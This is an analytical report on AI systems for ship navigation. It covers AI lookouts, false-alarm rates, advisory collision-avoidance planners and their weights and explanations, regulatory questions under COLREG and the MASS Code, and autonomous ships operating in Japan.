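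The gaze measurement may also understate the navigators' ability. They could have known about a ship from radar or AIS before looking at her, and they had little reason to look early at a harmless buoy. More importantly, the trial observed working navigators in daylight, in coastal waters that kept them busy. Supporters of AI observers are mainly concerned with the third hour of an uneventful watch, when an officer may not look at all. The AI's advantage then could be far greater than 24 seconds, but the Danish trial did not measure it.

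Jokela and Kauvo, at the Finnish research centre VTT, started from requirements proposed by ABB, a partner in their project. Under these requirements, a system should detect each relevant object 80 per cent of the time, a target adapted from the radar standard of eight scans out of ten. If misses were independent, the chance of missing an object in five successive images would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. In practice, glare, distance and low contrast persist from one image to the next, so the real chance may be much higher.

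In their shore tests near Helsinki, the software detected two large ferries 19 and 20 kilometres away, when each measured only about 7 by 12 pixels. They concluded that current cameras could meet the detection requirements in open sea in daylight, clear weather and wind no stronger than Beaufort 3, a gentle breeze. That is a broad conclusion to draw from tests with land-based cameras and ferries of more than 35,000 gross tonnage. The requirements also include detecting a boat 10 metres long and 2 metres high at 3.4 nautical miles. At the minimum resolution of 70 pixels per degree, it would be about six pixels long and little more than one pixel high. Detectors designed for tiny objects might detect it, since Blanke and colleagues cite one that could pick out a rigid inflatable boat at five pixels.

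Manufacturers' figures are more favourable. In a table that Maritime Reporter (2021) printed alongside ABB's argument, a camera detects a 4.7-metre boat at 3.8 kilometres, compared with 1.7 for a person looking straight at the boat and 0.1 for a person looking 30 degrees to one side. A ship approaching a drifting boat at 16 knots would cover those distances in nearly eight minutes, under three and a half minutes, and 12 seconds. But the camera in the table is a swivelling zoom model, and its view also narrows as it zooms in. One of the cameras in the VTT tests covers only half a degree at full zoom. Such a camera would have to be pointing at the boat already, or have a second, wider camera to direct it.

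Makers also disagree about where an observer is most useful. Kalevi Tervo of ABB, in Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026), places the "automation sweet spot" in good weather on the open sea, when little changes and crews get bored. Gross (2025), writing in *Op-Ed* after two ships collided near midnight off Denmark, instead stressed darkness and busy shipping lanes. The VTT requirements roughly cover the conditions Tervo describes. The Danish researchers showed that thermal cameras produce clear pictures at night but did not compare human and machine detection after dark.

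Fleet data could show things that camera tests cannot. An owner could count close encounters per thousand miles before and after installation, and compare the change with that on similar ships without the system. Torsten Pedersen, who took Orca AI's system from small trials to 100 ships at the shipowner Seaspan and now manages ships for CMA CGM's own fleet, says that Seaspan saw immediate safety improvements. He is a customer, so his opinion is more credible than a maker's, but the account in The Maritime Executive gives no near-miss rates or comparison group. Seaspan was also using the recordings to coach its captains, so even if it had measured an improvement, it could not tell whether the cause was the warnings on the bridge or the coaching from ashore.

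### Ten false alarms for two true ones

Even an accurate observer can produce mostly false alarms, because most objects at sea are harmless. Suppose it tracks 200 objects during a four-hour watch and 2 of them are dangerous. It catches 95 per cent of the dangerous objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average that gives 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 true alarms and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 false ones. The officer hears an alarm about every 20 minutes, and about five out of six of these alarms are false.

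The next table extends this example to ten watches, with 20 dangerous objects and 1,980 harmless ones, and shows what happens when a designer changes the system.

| System | True alarms | False alarms | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 19 | 99 | 1 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 20 | 99 | 0 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Alerts only if two such sensors agree | 18 | 5 | 2 |

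Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent greatly changes what the officer hears, while catching every danger hardly changes it, because there are 1,980 harmless objects and only 20 dangerous ones. For nine in ten alarms to be true, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in a thousand.

Designers reply that treating every detection as a separate chance to raise an alarm is misleading. The system can wait until an object has persisted for several seconds, ignore anything above the horizon, and sound an alarm only if CPA and TCPA are both small. It can show doubtful objects silently on a screen. Blanke and colleagues recommend tracking objects and combining the cameras with radar, AIS and the electronic chart, and they expected horizon detection to remove the clouds that their software had mistaken for ships. Designers can also argue that missing a boat, which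 may lead to deaths, is worse than a false alarm that makes the officer look out of the window.

These remedies would remove many false alarms, but some of them weaken the case for cameras. The last row of the table assumes that the two sensors make their errors independently. If the system waits for radar to confirm what the camera has found, the officer hears far fewer false alarms but may never hear about small boats that radar cannot detect, which were the main reason to install the camera. A better design would let a persistent camera track raise a quiet alert by itself that grows louder as the boat approaches.

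False alarms also do more harm than wasting a look outside if they lead officers to stop looking. Someone who has checked ten empty patches of sea may dismiss the eleventh alarm, as officers already do with some chart alarms. If officers ignored half of all alarms, a system that caught 95 per cent of dangers would alert them to fewer than half. A maker's detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the benefit. To find the actual benefit, researchers would have to measure how officers respond to alarms after weeks with the system.

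Even a warning that the officer believes may not prevent a collision. When the tanker *Apache* collided with the trawler *Serinah* in the Firth of Clyde, trained and experienced mariners on the tanker did not follow COLREG, according to MAIB's *Collision between the crude oil tanker Apache and the stern trawler Serinah* (2026). An observer can alert an officer to a trawler, but the officer still has to choose the right manoeuvre and carry it out in time.

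### When the system watches the officer

Cameras can also face inwards. An alertness monitor would check for closed eyes or a drooping head instead of waiting for a missed button press. In the earlier example of the sleeping officer, the watch alarm took twelve and a half minutes to reach the master. If a monitor had detected sleep after one minute and started the same alarm sequence, the master could have reached the bridge about four and a half minutes into the encounter. A turn to 030° at that point would still have cleared the other ship by about a mile.

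That calculation assumes a monitor that reliably recognises sleep. Such a monitor would be less useful against distraction, since a master chatting with the cook has his eyes open. Tracking the officer's gaze gives more information, but the Danish trial showed its limits. The glasses recorded which object outside a navigator looked at, but they could not distinguish between objects on a radar screen and did not work well enough at dusk or at night. A fixed camera with infrared lighting might work in the dark, but, like the glasses, it could not show whether the officer had understood the situation.

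Shipowners can also judge performance from ashore. At Seaspan, Pedersen's team analysed how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure, when errors have the worst consequences, then gave captains feedback and recognised those who did exceptionally well. They also found that some risky patterns came from decisions by local pilots, and the recordings gave both sides facts to discuss. Such analysis helps captains, who seldom get to compare their own manoeuvres with hundreds of others, and lets a company correct a habit before it causes an accident.

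The objection is that a training record is also a surveillance record, which an employer could use to discipline a captain or a prosecutor could use in court. Bensalhia reports that Sam Mayall, chief executive of the manufacturer Zelim, promotes AI cameras partly as a source of trusted records and forensic data after an incident. Jokela and Kauvo would restrict access to the video to authorised people and note that European data protection law applies. Those safeguards limit who can open the files but do not settle whether a manager with access may use them for discipline.

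Scores can also distort behaviour. Rule 8 calls for large, early changes of course, so a score that marked down sharp turns would penalise captains for following the rule. A manager ashore may also see a ship's track without knowing that the captain turned, for example, to avoid an unlit boat. Owners can reduce these problems by letting captains add their reasons and by keeping routine scores out of disciplinary proceedings.

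Pedersen himself thinks the technology helps able and motivated crews most, and doesn't help crews who are merely content to be on board. If he is right, it will help least on the badly run ships that most need a better lookout. Results from a company that chose the system and coached its captains also may not carry over to a company that installs it to save on crew.

### Can a camera keep the lookout that Rule 5 requires?

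Using a camera alongside a human lookout causes no legal difficulty, because a camera is one of the "available means" that Rule 5 requires a crew to use. It may add to the officer's duties, because an officer who ignores warnings from an installed, working system will find it harder to claim that the ship used all available means.

Replacing the human lookout is harder to justify. The rule requires sight and hearing "as well as" those other means, which suggests that a camera adds to the human senses. IMO's watchkeeping standards are also written for a human lookout, which makes it difficult to argue that cameras and microphones might provide the required sight and hearing. An owner could base that argument on the rule's wording, which places the duty on the vessel and does not specify whose senses it must use. The standards' conditions for letting the officer be the sole lookout already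 cause disputes. Motin claimed that good visibility had made a separate lookout unnecessary, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”* (2026), whereas MAIB had described the visibility as patchy.

ABB's *Electronic lookout function for increased ship safety* argues that SOLAS, the watchkeeping standards and COLREG describe the vision and hearing of a seafarer and need some adjustment. ABB would prefer rules that state what a lookout must achieve and the minimum information it needs. This suggests that the present wording does not clearly allow a camera to replace a person.

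Even under rules of that kind, the equipment would have to do everything a lookout does. The VTT requirements cover only visible-light cameras, so they leave out hearing. Fog signals are therefore not covered, though they matter most in poor visibility, when cameras work worst. The system must detect that something other than water is present, whereas Rule 5 calls for a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. The minimum field of view is 120 degrees ahead, which would miss a ship overtaking from behind. A human lookout must also watch for wrecks, debris and people in the water.

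A good lookout does some things that no list of requirements mentions. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant who took part in the VTT project, points out in Marine Link that a lookout who knows the passage plan may step in when the officer is distracted. Before regulators could ask for proof that a machine was "equal or better", they would need to define how well human lookouts perform. ABB calls this the main challenge, because the regulations describe human performance only vaguely and performance varies from person to person.

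Tervo would go further and let officers leave the bridge under certain conditions on a quiet open sea. The argument that judgement stays with the officer then depends on how quickly the officer can return and understand the situation. A flag government might approve such a plan under the voluntary MASS Code, but the Code does not amend COLREG. Until IMO changes Rule 5 or agrees on how to interpret it, an owner who relies on cameras alone risks a ruling that the ship had no proper lookout if it is in a collision.

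## The case for AI as an advisor

After a warning, the officer still has to devise a manoeuvre that clears every ship nearby, obeys the collision rules and keeps to deep water. Supporters of AI advisors argue that a computer can try dozens of courses and speeds in the time an officer takes to try one. The officer then adds knowledge of local waters, a sense of what other crews are likely to do, and responsibility for the result, all of which the software lacks. *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) quotes a navigator who would let "the computer do the mathematical work" and then use his seamanship to decide. An advisor also fits the existing watchkeeping rules, because the officer still orders every turn.

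### Who supports it

Makers often describe their products as advisors. MarineLink's *SafeNav To Improve Ship Collision-Avoidance* presents SafeNav, a current system, as a digital "co-pilot" that gives the bridge real-time guidance. Its founder, Captain Jørgen Grindevoll, says that better sensors alone "only provide fragmented information" and that ships lack a system to combine it for a decision.

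Some shipowners agree, with conditions. *From tools to trust* (Ifrah, 2026) reports on a panel that the manufacturer Orca AI held in Oslo. Nils Aden of the Harren Group called AI a helpful tool but said that "ultimate responsibility is clearly with the human on board". Trym Otto Sjølie of SFL Management wanted more from the display, saying that "you need to understand how it arrives at its answer". Ifrah works for Orca AI, so the account is better evidence of its guests' views than of shipowners' views generally. Aden also limited his statement to "as of now", and Orca AI's own speaker compared its Co-Captain function to "a super-smart autopilot", which sounds like more than advice.

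Gardner's *Designing the digital crew member* reports the personal views of two members of the automation advisory group at the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. Jaquelyn Burton, who also designs equipment for Kongsberg Maritime, wants technology to become "a tool and partner of the bridge team". But she expects deep-sea ships to move beyond decision support to unmanned bridges, so she probably sees the advisor as an intermediate stage. John Owen, a former marine insurer, warns that the customer for new equipment is too often a shipyard building at the lowest price. An advisor chosen on price may meet every requirement and still be awkward to use at night.

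The position of officers' unions is harder to establish. The Nautilus Federation's 2018 survey of maritime professionals, which Aylward and colleagues cite, found strong opposition to crewless ships, but that is little evidence of how they would view a system that leaves the crew in place.

### How software arrives at a course

Officers have long been able to test turns one at a time with the radar's trial manoeuvre function. According to Wärtsilä's *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation*, greater processing power made it possible to test all possible manoeuvres and pick the best. The company's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) does this to suggest a change of course or speed, and can show on the chart how the traffic would develop. An earlier Polish system, NAVDEC, dates from 2012. When Wärtsilä described AIM, only ports had used it.

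In the crossing, an advisor of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. It predicts the traffic. AIM assumes that every other ship keeps her course and speed, so it would expect the ship to starboard to continue west at 14 knots.
2. It generates candidates. Headings from 90° left to 90° right in steps of 10°, each at four speeds, make 76 manoeuvres.
3. It discards those that break COLREG or run aground. A 30° turn to port would pass 1.9 miles clear, compared with 1.4 miles for the same turn to starboard, but own ship would cross ahead of the other, which Rule 15 tells her to avoid. If the chart shows a shoal to the north-east, any heading that leads on to it goes too.
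4. It ranks what is left by passing distance, delay and size of turn.
5. It displays the winner, perhaps with the runners-up, and recalculates as the ships move.

*Smart collision avoidance for ferries and passenger vessels*, from Ferry Shipping News, describes a current system for ferries that combines radar, AIS and chart data, checks the encounter against COLREG, calculates a course and speed that suit the ship's handling, and recommends them to the crew.

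Not every planner discards rule-breaking manoeuvres outright. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, use one that gives each candidate seven costs and recommends the candidate with the lowest total:

total cost = f₁ + f₂ + … + f₇

One cost measures the risk of collision, and two relate to COLREG. Two more rise as the ship departs from her planned course and speed. The last two rise when the new choice differs from the previous one. Without them, the planner, which runs every five seconds, might alternate between courses of 030° and 040°. In a planner of this kind, breaking a rule adds to the cost, but the planner can still choose a manoeuvre that breaks one if its total cost is the lowest. This flexibility is useful when Rule 2 calls for a departure from the other rules, but it also means that "takes account of COLREG" is a weaker claim than "complies with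 COLREG".

The first step can also go wrong. If the other ship turned 20° to port just as own ship turned to 030°, they would pass less than half a mile apart instead of 1.4 miles. The other ship should normally avoid that turn under Rule 17, but might make it to keep clear of a third ship that own ship's officer has noticed and the software has not considered. The navigators who tried AIM called its view "egocentric" because it considered only own ship's encounters, not those between the other ships.

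### How the weights decide the turn

Three of the candidates are immediate turns to starboard of 20°, 30° and 40°. The 20° turn gives a CPA of about 0.9 mile and the 40° turn about 2.0 miles, again ignoring the time a ship takes to turn. To compare their delays, suppose own ship holds the new heading for 20 minutes, then spends another 20 returning to her track at the same angle.

A simple ranking could give each turn three penalties. The distance penalty is the shortfall from a desired 2 miles, divided by 2 miles. The delay penalty is the delay divided by 10 minutes, and the turn penalty is the angle divided by 60°.

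| Turn | CPA (miles) | Delay (minutes) | Distance penalty | Delay penalty | Turn penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 30° | 1.44 | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 40° | 1.96 | 9.4 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The software adds the penalties and recommends the option with the lowest total. If the designer doubles or triples only the weight of the distance penalty, the recommendation changes each time.

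| Weight on distance | Total for 20° | Total for 30° | Total for 40° | Recommended heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 020° |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 030° |
| 3 | 2.22 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 040° |

The ships, the sea and the rules are the same in every row. Whoever sets the weights therefore helps choose the manoeuvre, possibly years earlier and in an office. An owner who wants to save fuel could lower the weight on distance, and the officer would see only that the system now recommends smaller turns. The 2 miles, 10 minutes and 60° are also choices, and changing any of them has the same effect as changing a weight.

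The turn penalty also works against Rule 8's call for readily noticeable turns, so a designer would need to add a minimum turn angle. Otherwise, a loose distance limit could lead to advice to turn only slightly. Aylward and colleagues set AIM's limit at 0.5 mile for their simulated traffic, and in this crossing a turn of just 13° would satisfy it.

In the middle row, 030° and 040° differ by only 0.05. An officer who knows that fishing boats work to the north-east, or that the other ship steers erratically, could easily have good reason to prefer one over the other, but a display that shows only the top option hides how close they were.

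### What an explanation can show

An explanation can give the reason for a proposal, the uncertainty in it, or the alternative that the software rejected. Jose and colleagues combine the reason and the rejected alternative in what they call a contrastive explanation. The software compares its proposal with another manoeuvre, finds the criterion on which the proposal has the greatest advantage, and writes a sentence about it.

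With a weight of 2 on distance, the method would explain choosing 030° over 020° by distance, because the ships pass 1.4 miles apart instead of 0.9. It would explain choosing 030° over 040° by delay, because own ship loses about five minutes instead of nine. Both explanations are short and true, but the method considers only the criteria on which the proposal does better, so the second would leave out that the ships pass half a mile farther apart on 040°. An officer deciding whether to overrule the system needs that fact most. The display could state the largest advantage of each manoeuvre.

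An explanation also cannot reveal something that the software never detected. If the system missed the fishing boat to starboard, its reasons for 030° will look just as convincing. A list of the vessels it took into account is more useful here, because the officer can compare it with the view from the window. The screen that Jose and colleagues designed includes such a list.

Uncertainty is harder to express. A system could report that the CPA falls from 1.4 to 1.2 miles if the other ship is making 12 knots instead of 14, so the officer knows to watch that ship's speed. This is more helpful than reporting 75 per cent confidence in 030°, which the officer can't do much with.

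### Do explanations improve decisions?

The best maritime evidence concerns how well navigators understand the system. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 simple and complex traffic situations. The researchers varied, over four levels, how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More information improved the navigators' situational awareness without adding to their mental workload. It also made up for the added difficulty of complex traffic when they had to comprehend the system's reasoning.

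However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning, so the researchers advise care in time-critical uses.

The gains may also depend on what the display shows. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested several layers of information on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, much as AIM's users valued "play ahead". But the layers did not improve every aspect of awareness. They also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which would limit the benefit of understanding a proposal better if officers became less inclined to question it.

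An AI advisor's value depends mostly on whether officers accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) found some evidence across safety-critical fields that transparency helps with both. The evidence from ships is more limited.

Jose and colleagues showed contrastive explanations to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officer certificates. Each watched four videos of encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the system's proposal. All four accepted it in the two encounters with a single ship. Three accepted it when their own ship had to give way to one crossing ship and keep its course and speed for another. When two ships approached head-on, three declined and wanted instead to talk to the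 other ships and make a different manoeuvre, which would have broken a collision rule.

This refusal supports the case for an advisor, because the officers contributed something the planner could not. It also suggests that the advice was least acceptable in one of the encounters where help would be most valuable. The mariners rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the proposed track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

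The study had four participants and no trials without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations changed anyone's decision. Own ship was also an agile 8-metre boat in calm water, and the software had every other vessel's exact position. One mariner expected the comparisons to be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly and leave less room to correct a poor choice.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) was a larger study that tested actual choices, but with psychology students. Their advisor was imperfect and weighed distance, efficiency and the collision rules equally. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the advisor took the rules into account. They followed its correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study whose advisor ignored the rules.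 Because the two groups came from different studies, the explanation given to the students may not account for the whole difference.

In the second experiment, some of the 56 students also saw how confident the advisor was. This did not change how often they followed its advice (75 per cent with the figure and 72 without) or how safely they passed. This may be partly because the displayed confidence varied so little. It was 65 to 69 per cent on hard problems, where the advisor was wrong 41 per cent of the time, and 75 to 80 per cent on easy ones, where it was never wrong. A difference of about ten points gave students little reason to treat the two kinds of advice differently, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular display than against showing uncertainty in general.

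Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand, since they help in some encounters and get in the way in others. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) review 100 studies and propose a system that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. That could reduce overload, but the system might misjudge the officer's state and hide a reason the officer needs. Showing explanations on demand is a cruder approach, but it leaves the choice with the officer.

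### Assistants that answer questions

Three of the four mariners wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre themselves. A language model, software that generates text in reply to ordinary questions, could let them do this by voice. The officer might ask, "Why not slow down?" The planner would then calculate that cutting speed immediately from 15 knots to 10 gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of about 1.0 mile, and the language model would put the answer into words.

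The planner should do the calculation because a language model can produce a fluent sentence with a wrong number. If the output were 1.9 miles instead of 1.0, the officer could not tell from the wording. Displaying the planner's figures and track next to the answer would make such an error easier to catch. Talking also takes time and attention, so an assistant is better suited to planning a passage than to the last minutes of an encounter.

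Molloy (2025) writes in *The transformation of maritime operations* that language models in shore-based systems are already beginning to affect masters' freedom to decide. He gives no example, and researchers have yet to measure this effect on working bridges. But the concern is plausible, because a shore office can use such a model to produce detailed, well-worded recommendations for a whole fleet at almost no cost.

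### When advice comes from ashore

Shore-side advice predates language models. According to its *Bulgaria VTMIS*, Wärtsilä delivered a centre with AIM to the Bulgarian port of Varna in December 2019. In such a centre, the software advises an operator who monitors traffic near the port and can radio the ship. The ship's officer then hears a human voice and may not know that software calculated the proposal, let alone how its weights were set.

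Company offices are also taking on more of this work. Sjølie told the Oslo panel that responsibility stays on board while analytical tasks move ashore, where there is more capacity. This helps with weather, routes and port arrivals, since specialists can spend an hour on a question that an officer has to fit in between other duties. Afloat's *AI Already Driving Uncrewed Vessels—but Humans Still Essential, NMCI Conference Hears* (2026) reports that speakers at an Irish seafarers' conference described a mixture of onboard crews with shore-based monitoring and "decision-making", which goes beyond advice.

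Advice from an employer can become an instruction without anyone saying so. Suppose a company asks masters to explain in writing whenever they reject a recommended course, but not when they accept one. A master who follows poor advice can say the office recommended it, while one who rejects advice and then has a near miss has to defend that decision alone. After a few months, most masters will probably accept any recommendation that isn't plainly dangerous and will no longer really be choosing the course, even though the system is still called an advisor.

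Companies could reduce this pressure by reviewing accepted and rejected advice in the same way and sharing the weights with their crews. They could also keep the office out of close encounters, since staff ashore may not see the fishing boat and every exchange by radio or text takes time.

### Is there time to check?

The strongest objection to AI advisors is that the officer may not be able to check their advice before acting. The officer can then follow or ignore the advice but cannot judge it, and is still responsible for a choice that the software has in effect made.

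There is enough time in the crossing to check the 30° turn, because a two-minute check reduces the clearance only from 1.44 miles to about 1.25. The advice could also come earlier. Aylward and colleagues set AIM to make suggestions 20 to 24 minutes before the closest point, when these two ships would still have been roughly 7 to 8 miles apart.

Supporters can also reply that the officer doesn't need to repeat the whole calculation, only to check what the software may not know, such as whether there is a boat to starboard or whether the other ship is about to turn for a port. This division of labour is fair as long as the arithmetic is reliable and the officer knows which assumptions to check. It works less well when five other ships are nearby and each possible turn affects several of them.

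The objection holds when the danger appears late. If the software first detects an unlit boat half a mile ahead, a ship at 15 knots will reach it in two minutes, and it will be too late to turn well before that. The students in Pharmer and colleagues' experiments had eight seconds to act on a recommendation, and in the second experiment they followed wrong advice about half the time. Explanations might not help, because the navigators studied by van de Merwe and colleagues took longer to understand the system when it showed its reasoning.

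Some of the checking can be done in advance. Jose and colleagues' software simulates how the traffic will move, so it can present a manoeuvre before the ship needs to start it. An advisor could also display an escape heading throughout the watch, which the officer would check every few minutes against the traffic and the chart. If a boat appeared, the officer could order that turn at once. For anything too close for the officer to handle even with a prepared turn, the owner has to slow the ship or let it turn without waiting for an order.

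## The case for AI as a decision-maker within set limits

Supporters of AI decision-makers want software to turn the ship without waiting for an order, in routine encounters as well as emergencies. Such a system can alter course day or night while the other ship is still 6 miles away, when a turn gains the most room. An officer freed from easy encounters can concentrate on difficult ones, prepare for the next port or rest.

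Supporters also argue that routine decisions should pass to the machine because people are poor monitors, as MAIB's chief inspector warned. Opponents can reply that an officer who supervises a decision-making system is also monitoring, with even less to do. The supporters' argument works only if nobody has to watch the system continuously. The software must then detect when it needs help and keep the ship safe until someone comes.

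Consistency is another argument for AI. The manufacturer Robosys Automation compared its VOYAGER AI software with people setting courses in simulators at the Australian Maritime College. The people differed in reaction time and willingness to take risks, while the software's choices were "in the middle of the pack", the company's strategy chief, Nigel Lee, told Marine Link. He gave no figures. A typical course isn't necessarily safe, but other crews can anticipate it more easily.

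Because software behaves consistently, a fault in a popular product could cause the same bad turn on hundreds of ships, whereas a tired officer endangers one. The maker can correct the fault on every affected ship, but under the MASS Code a major update may require a further survey of each ship.

### With a crew or without one

Some supporters want to keep a crew aboard. ABB's Tervo, for example, would let the officer leave the bridge but not the ship. Others want crewless ships. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese philanthropic body that funds autonomous shipping, aims for half of Japan's coastal ships to be crewless by 2040, according to Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026).

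*Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, gives the reasons for letting AI make decisions. Coastal crews are ageing and short-handed, some ferry routes to remote islands may close, and human error accounts for about 80 per cent of maritime accidents. The shortage of seafarers is an argument for smaller crews, so a system that only lets the officer rest does little to solve it. The safety argument doesn't require anyone to leave the ship. The 80 per cent figure also leaves out the accidents that people prevented, and people can also make mistakes when they design and maintain software.

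*Autonomous ships are on the horizon*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, supports autonomous ships but not yet an AI in command. The institute's researchers consider AI well suited to observing. They object to letting it make safety-critical decisions because its training data are finite and nobody can yet measure how certain it is. When several ships meet at close quarters, it may end up guessing. They want operators ashore to monitor the ship and take over when navigation is complex or the AI is uncertain.

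The usual reply is that software need not handle every situation if its owner limits where and when it may act. The software must still recognise when a situation lies outside those limits, so the difficulty remains in another form. The objection also applies more to some parts of a system than to others. The neural network that identifies what the cameras have detected infers from past examples, whereas a planner that calculates a score for each manoeuvre does not.

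### From a decision to the rudder

An AI decision-maker detects other ships as an observer does and compares manoeuvres as an advisor does. It must also carry out the chosen manoeuvre, check that its own ship responds, and decide when to return to the original course. It repeats this loop every few seconds.

To turn from north to 030°, a simple steering program could set the rudder by this rule:

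rudder angle = K₁ × (ordered heading − actual heading) − K₂ × rate of turn

The first term turns the ship towards the new heading, and the second stops her from swinging past it. Suppose K₁ is 1 and K₂ is 20 seconds. At the start the rule gives 30° of starboard rudder. When the ship reaches 020° and is turning at half a degree per second, the two terms cancel and the rudder returns to the middle. At 025°, if she is still turning at that rate, the rule gives 5° of port rudder to slow the swing. If the heading doesn't change at all, the steering gear may have failed, and the software must raise an alarm instead of repeating its order.

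The program has to test the turn back to the old course as carefully as the turn away. After the turn to 030°, the predicted CPA is 1.4 miles, so a crude program would detect no danger and steer north again. If it did so after five minutes, the ships would pass less than 0.4 mile apart, whereas if it waited fourteen minutes, until they were at their closest, the passing distance would still be about 1.4 miles.

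### Five terms for what happens when something fails

IMO's MASS Code sets limits at two levels. The operational envelope covers the whole ship, including where it may operate, in what weather and traffic, and who does which task. IMO's examples of possible limits include visibility, sea state and the number of ships within six nautical miles. An operational design domain covers one system, such as a camera, and the system should be able to detect whether it is still inside that domain.

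If one system leaves its design domain but the ship can stay within her envelope, she is in a degraded state and may carry on. If she cannot stay within the envelope, she should enter a fallback state, which her designers have defined and tested in advance. If she goes beyond that state, the crew or the system should activate a contingency plan. However, IMO's chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for operation at a reduced performance level, which sounds more like a degraded state.

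The example of a ship that loses a camera in fog shows how the terms work together. Suppose a cargo ship is under software control at 15 knots while an officer on the bridge plans the next port call. The owner's envelope lets the software steer at that speed if visibility is at least 2 miles. If visibility is lower, but at least half a mile, the software may steer only at 8 knots or less and with both radar and a thermal camera working.

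| What happens | State of the ship | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility is 5 miles and everything works | Normal operation | Keeps to 15 knots, and the software chooses any turns |
| Fog cuts visibility to 1 mile, so the colour cameras leave their design domain | Degraded state | Slows to 8 knots, sounds fog signals and informs the officer |
| The thermal camera fails | Fallback state | Alerts the officer and master, slows to the lowest speed at which she still steers, and avoids radar contacts until a person takes over |
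| Nobody has taken over, and the radar fails | Contingency plan | Stops, sounds the signal for a stopped ship, wakes the crew and warns nearby ships by radio |

If the officer takes over at the third step, the contingency plan is never needed. The software gets control back only when the ship is within its envelope again, for instance because the fog has lifted.

The thermal camera matters even though the radar still works, because radar may miss a small boat. Slowing from 15 knots to 8 gives the officer more time, because the ship then takes seven and a half minutes to cover a mile instead of four. IMO also wants an alert when a critical system is about to leave its design domain, so the officer could have heard about the fog before the ship slowed.

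No single fallback state suits every place. Moving slowly is sensible in open water but can be dangerous in a busy lane with faster ships astern, and a stopped ship may drift ashore. IMO therefore allows several fallback states, and the risk assessment may require more than one to be available at any time. An autonomous ship cannot expect others to make room for her, since IMO gives her no privilege over conventional ships. COLREG generally requires other vessels to keep clear of a ship "not under command", which means one that exceptional circumstances have left unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. A ship with a working rudder and engine and an officer to use them probably doesn't qualify.

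The part of this example most likely to fail is the measurement of visibility. If the software measures visibility as 3 miles when it is 1 mile, the ship stays at 15 knots and nothing in the table happens. The software can check its measurement by looking for ships that radar has located, but this does not work when no ships are nearby. An instrument that measures fog at the mast cannot detect a fog bank ahead. An owner can allow for these errors by setting a cautious limit and having the officer confirm the visibility whenever the forecast includes fog.

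### What operates in late 2026

Japan has the most extensive programme, MEGURI2040, which the Nippon Foundation runs with more than 50 companies and organisations. Four of its ships have government approval for commercial service with automation "equivalent to Level 4". The Nippon Foundation (2026) borrowed this term from self-driving cars, where it means fully automated operation in a designated area under certain conditions. It differs from level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer only suggests an action.

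The passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* was the first of the four to enter service. It operates in the Seto Inland Sea and can carry 500 passengers, according to an update from The Nippon Foundation. Its system adjusts course, steering and propulsion under defined conditions, while experienced crew stay aboard and can override it, according to the foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. The approved software doesn't necessarily steer on every trip. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the operator planned to make full use of the functions once the crew knew the system better.

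The container ship *Genbu* is the only one of the project's four ships that was built new. It has sailed commercially between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January 2026. Its systems plan routes around traffic and can berth the ship automatically. Government inspectors checked that the sensors and route planner worked properly before approving the ship. The head of Ikous, the company that manages it, described the technology to Mynavi News as a partner that supports seafarers, which is more modest than the project's goal of crewless ships.

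The other two are existing ships with new equipment. *Hokuren Maru No. 2* carries lorries and trailers between Kushiro and Hitachi, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Japan's 1st RORO Autonomous Vessel Certification* (2026). The container ship *Mikage* received approval in March. Centres ashore monitor all four ships. On 27 March, one centre supported *Genbu* at a Tokyo pier and the ferry at sea at the same time. This matters economically because a crewless ship saves little labour if she needs her own operator ashore.

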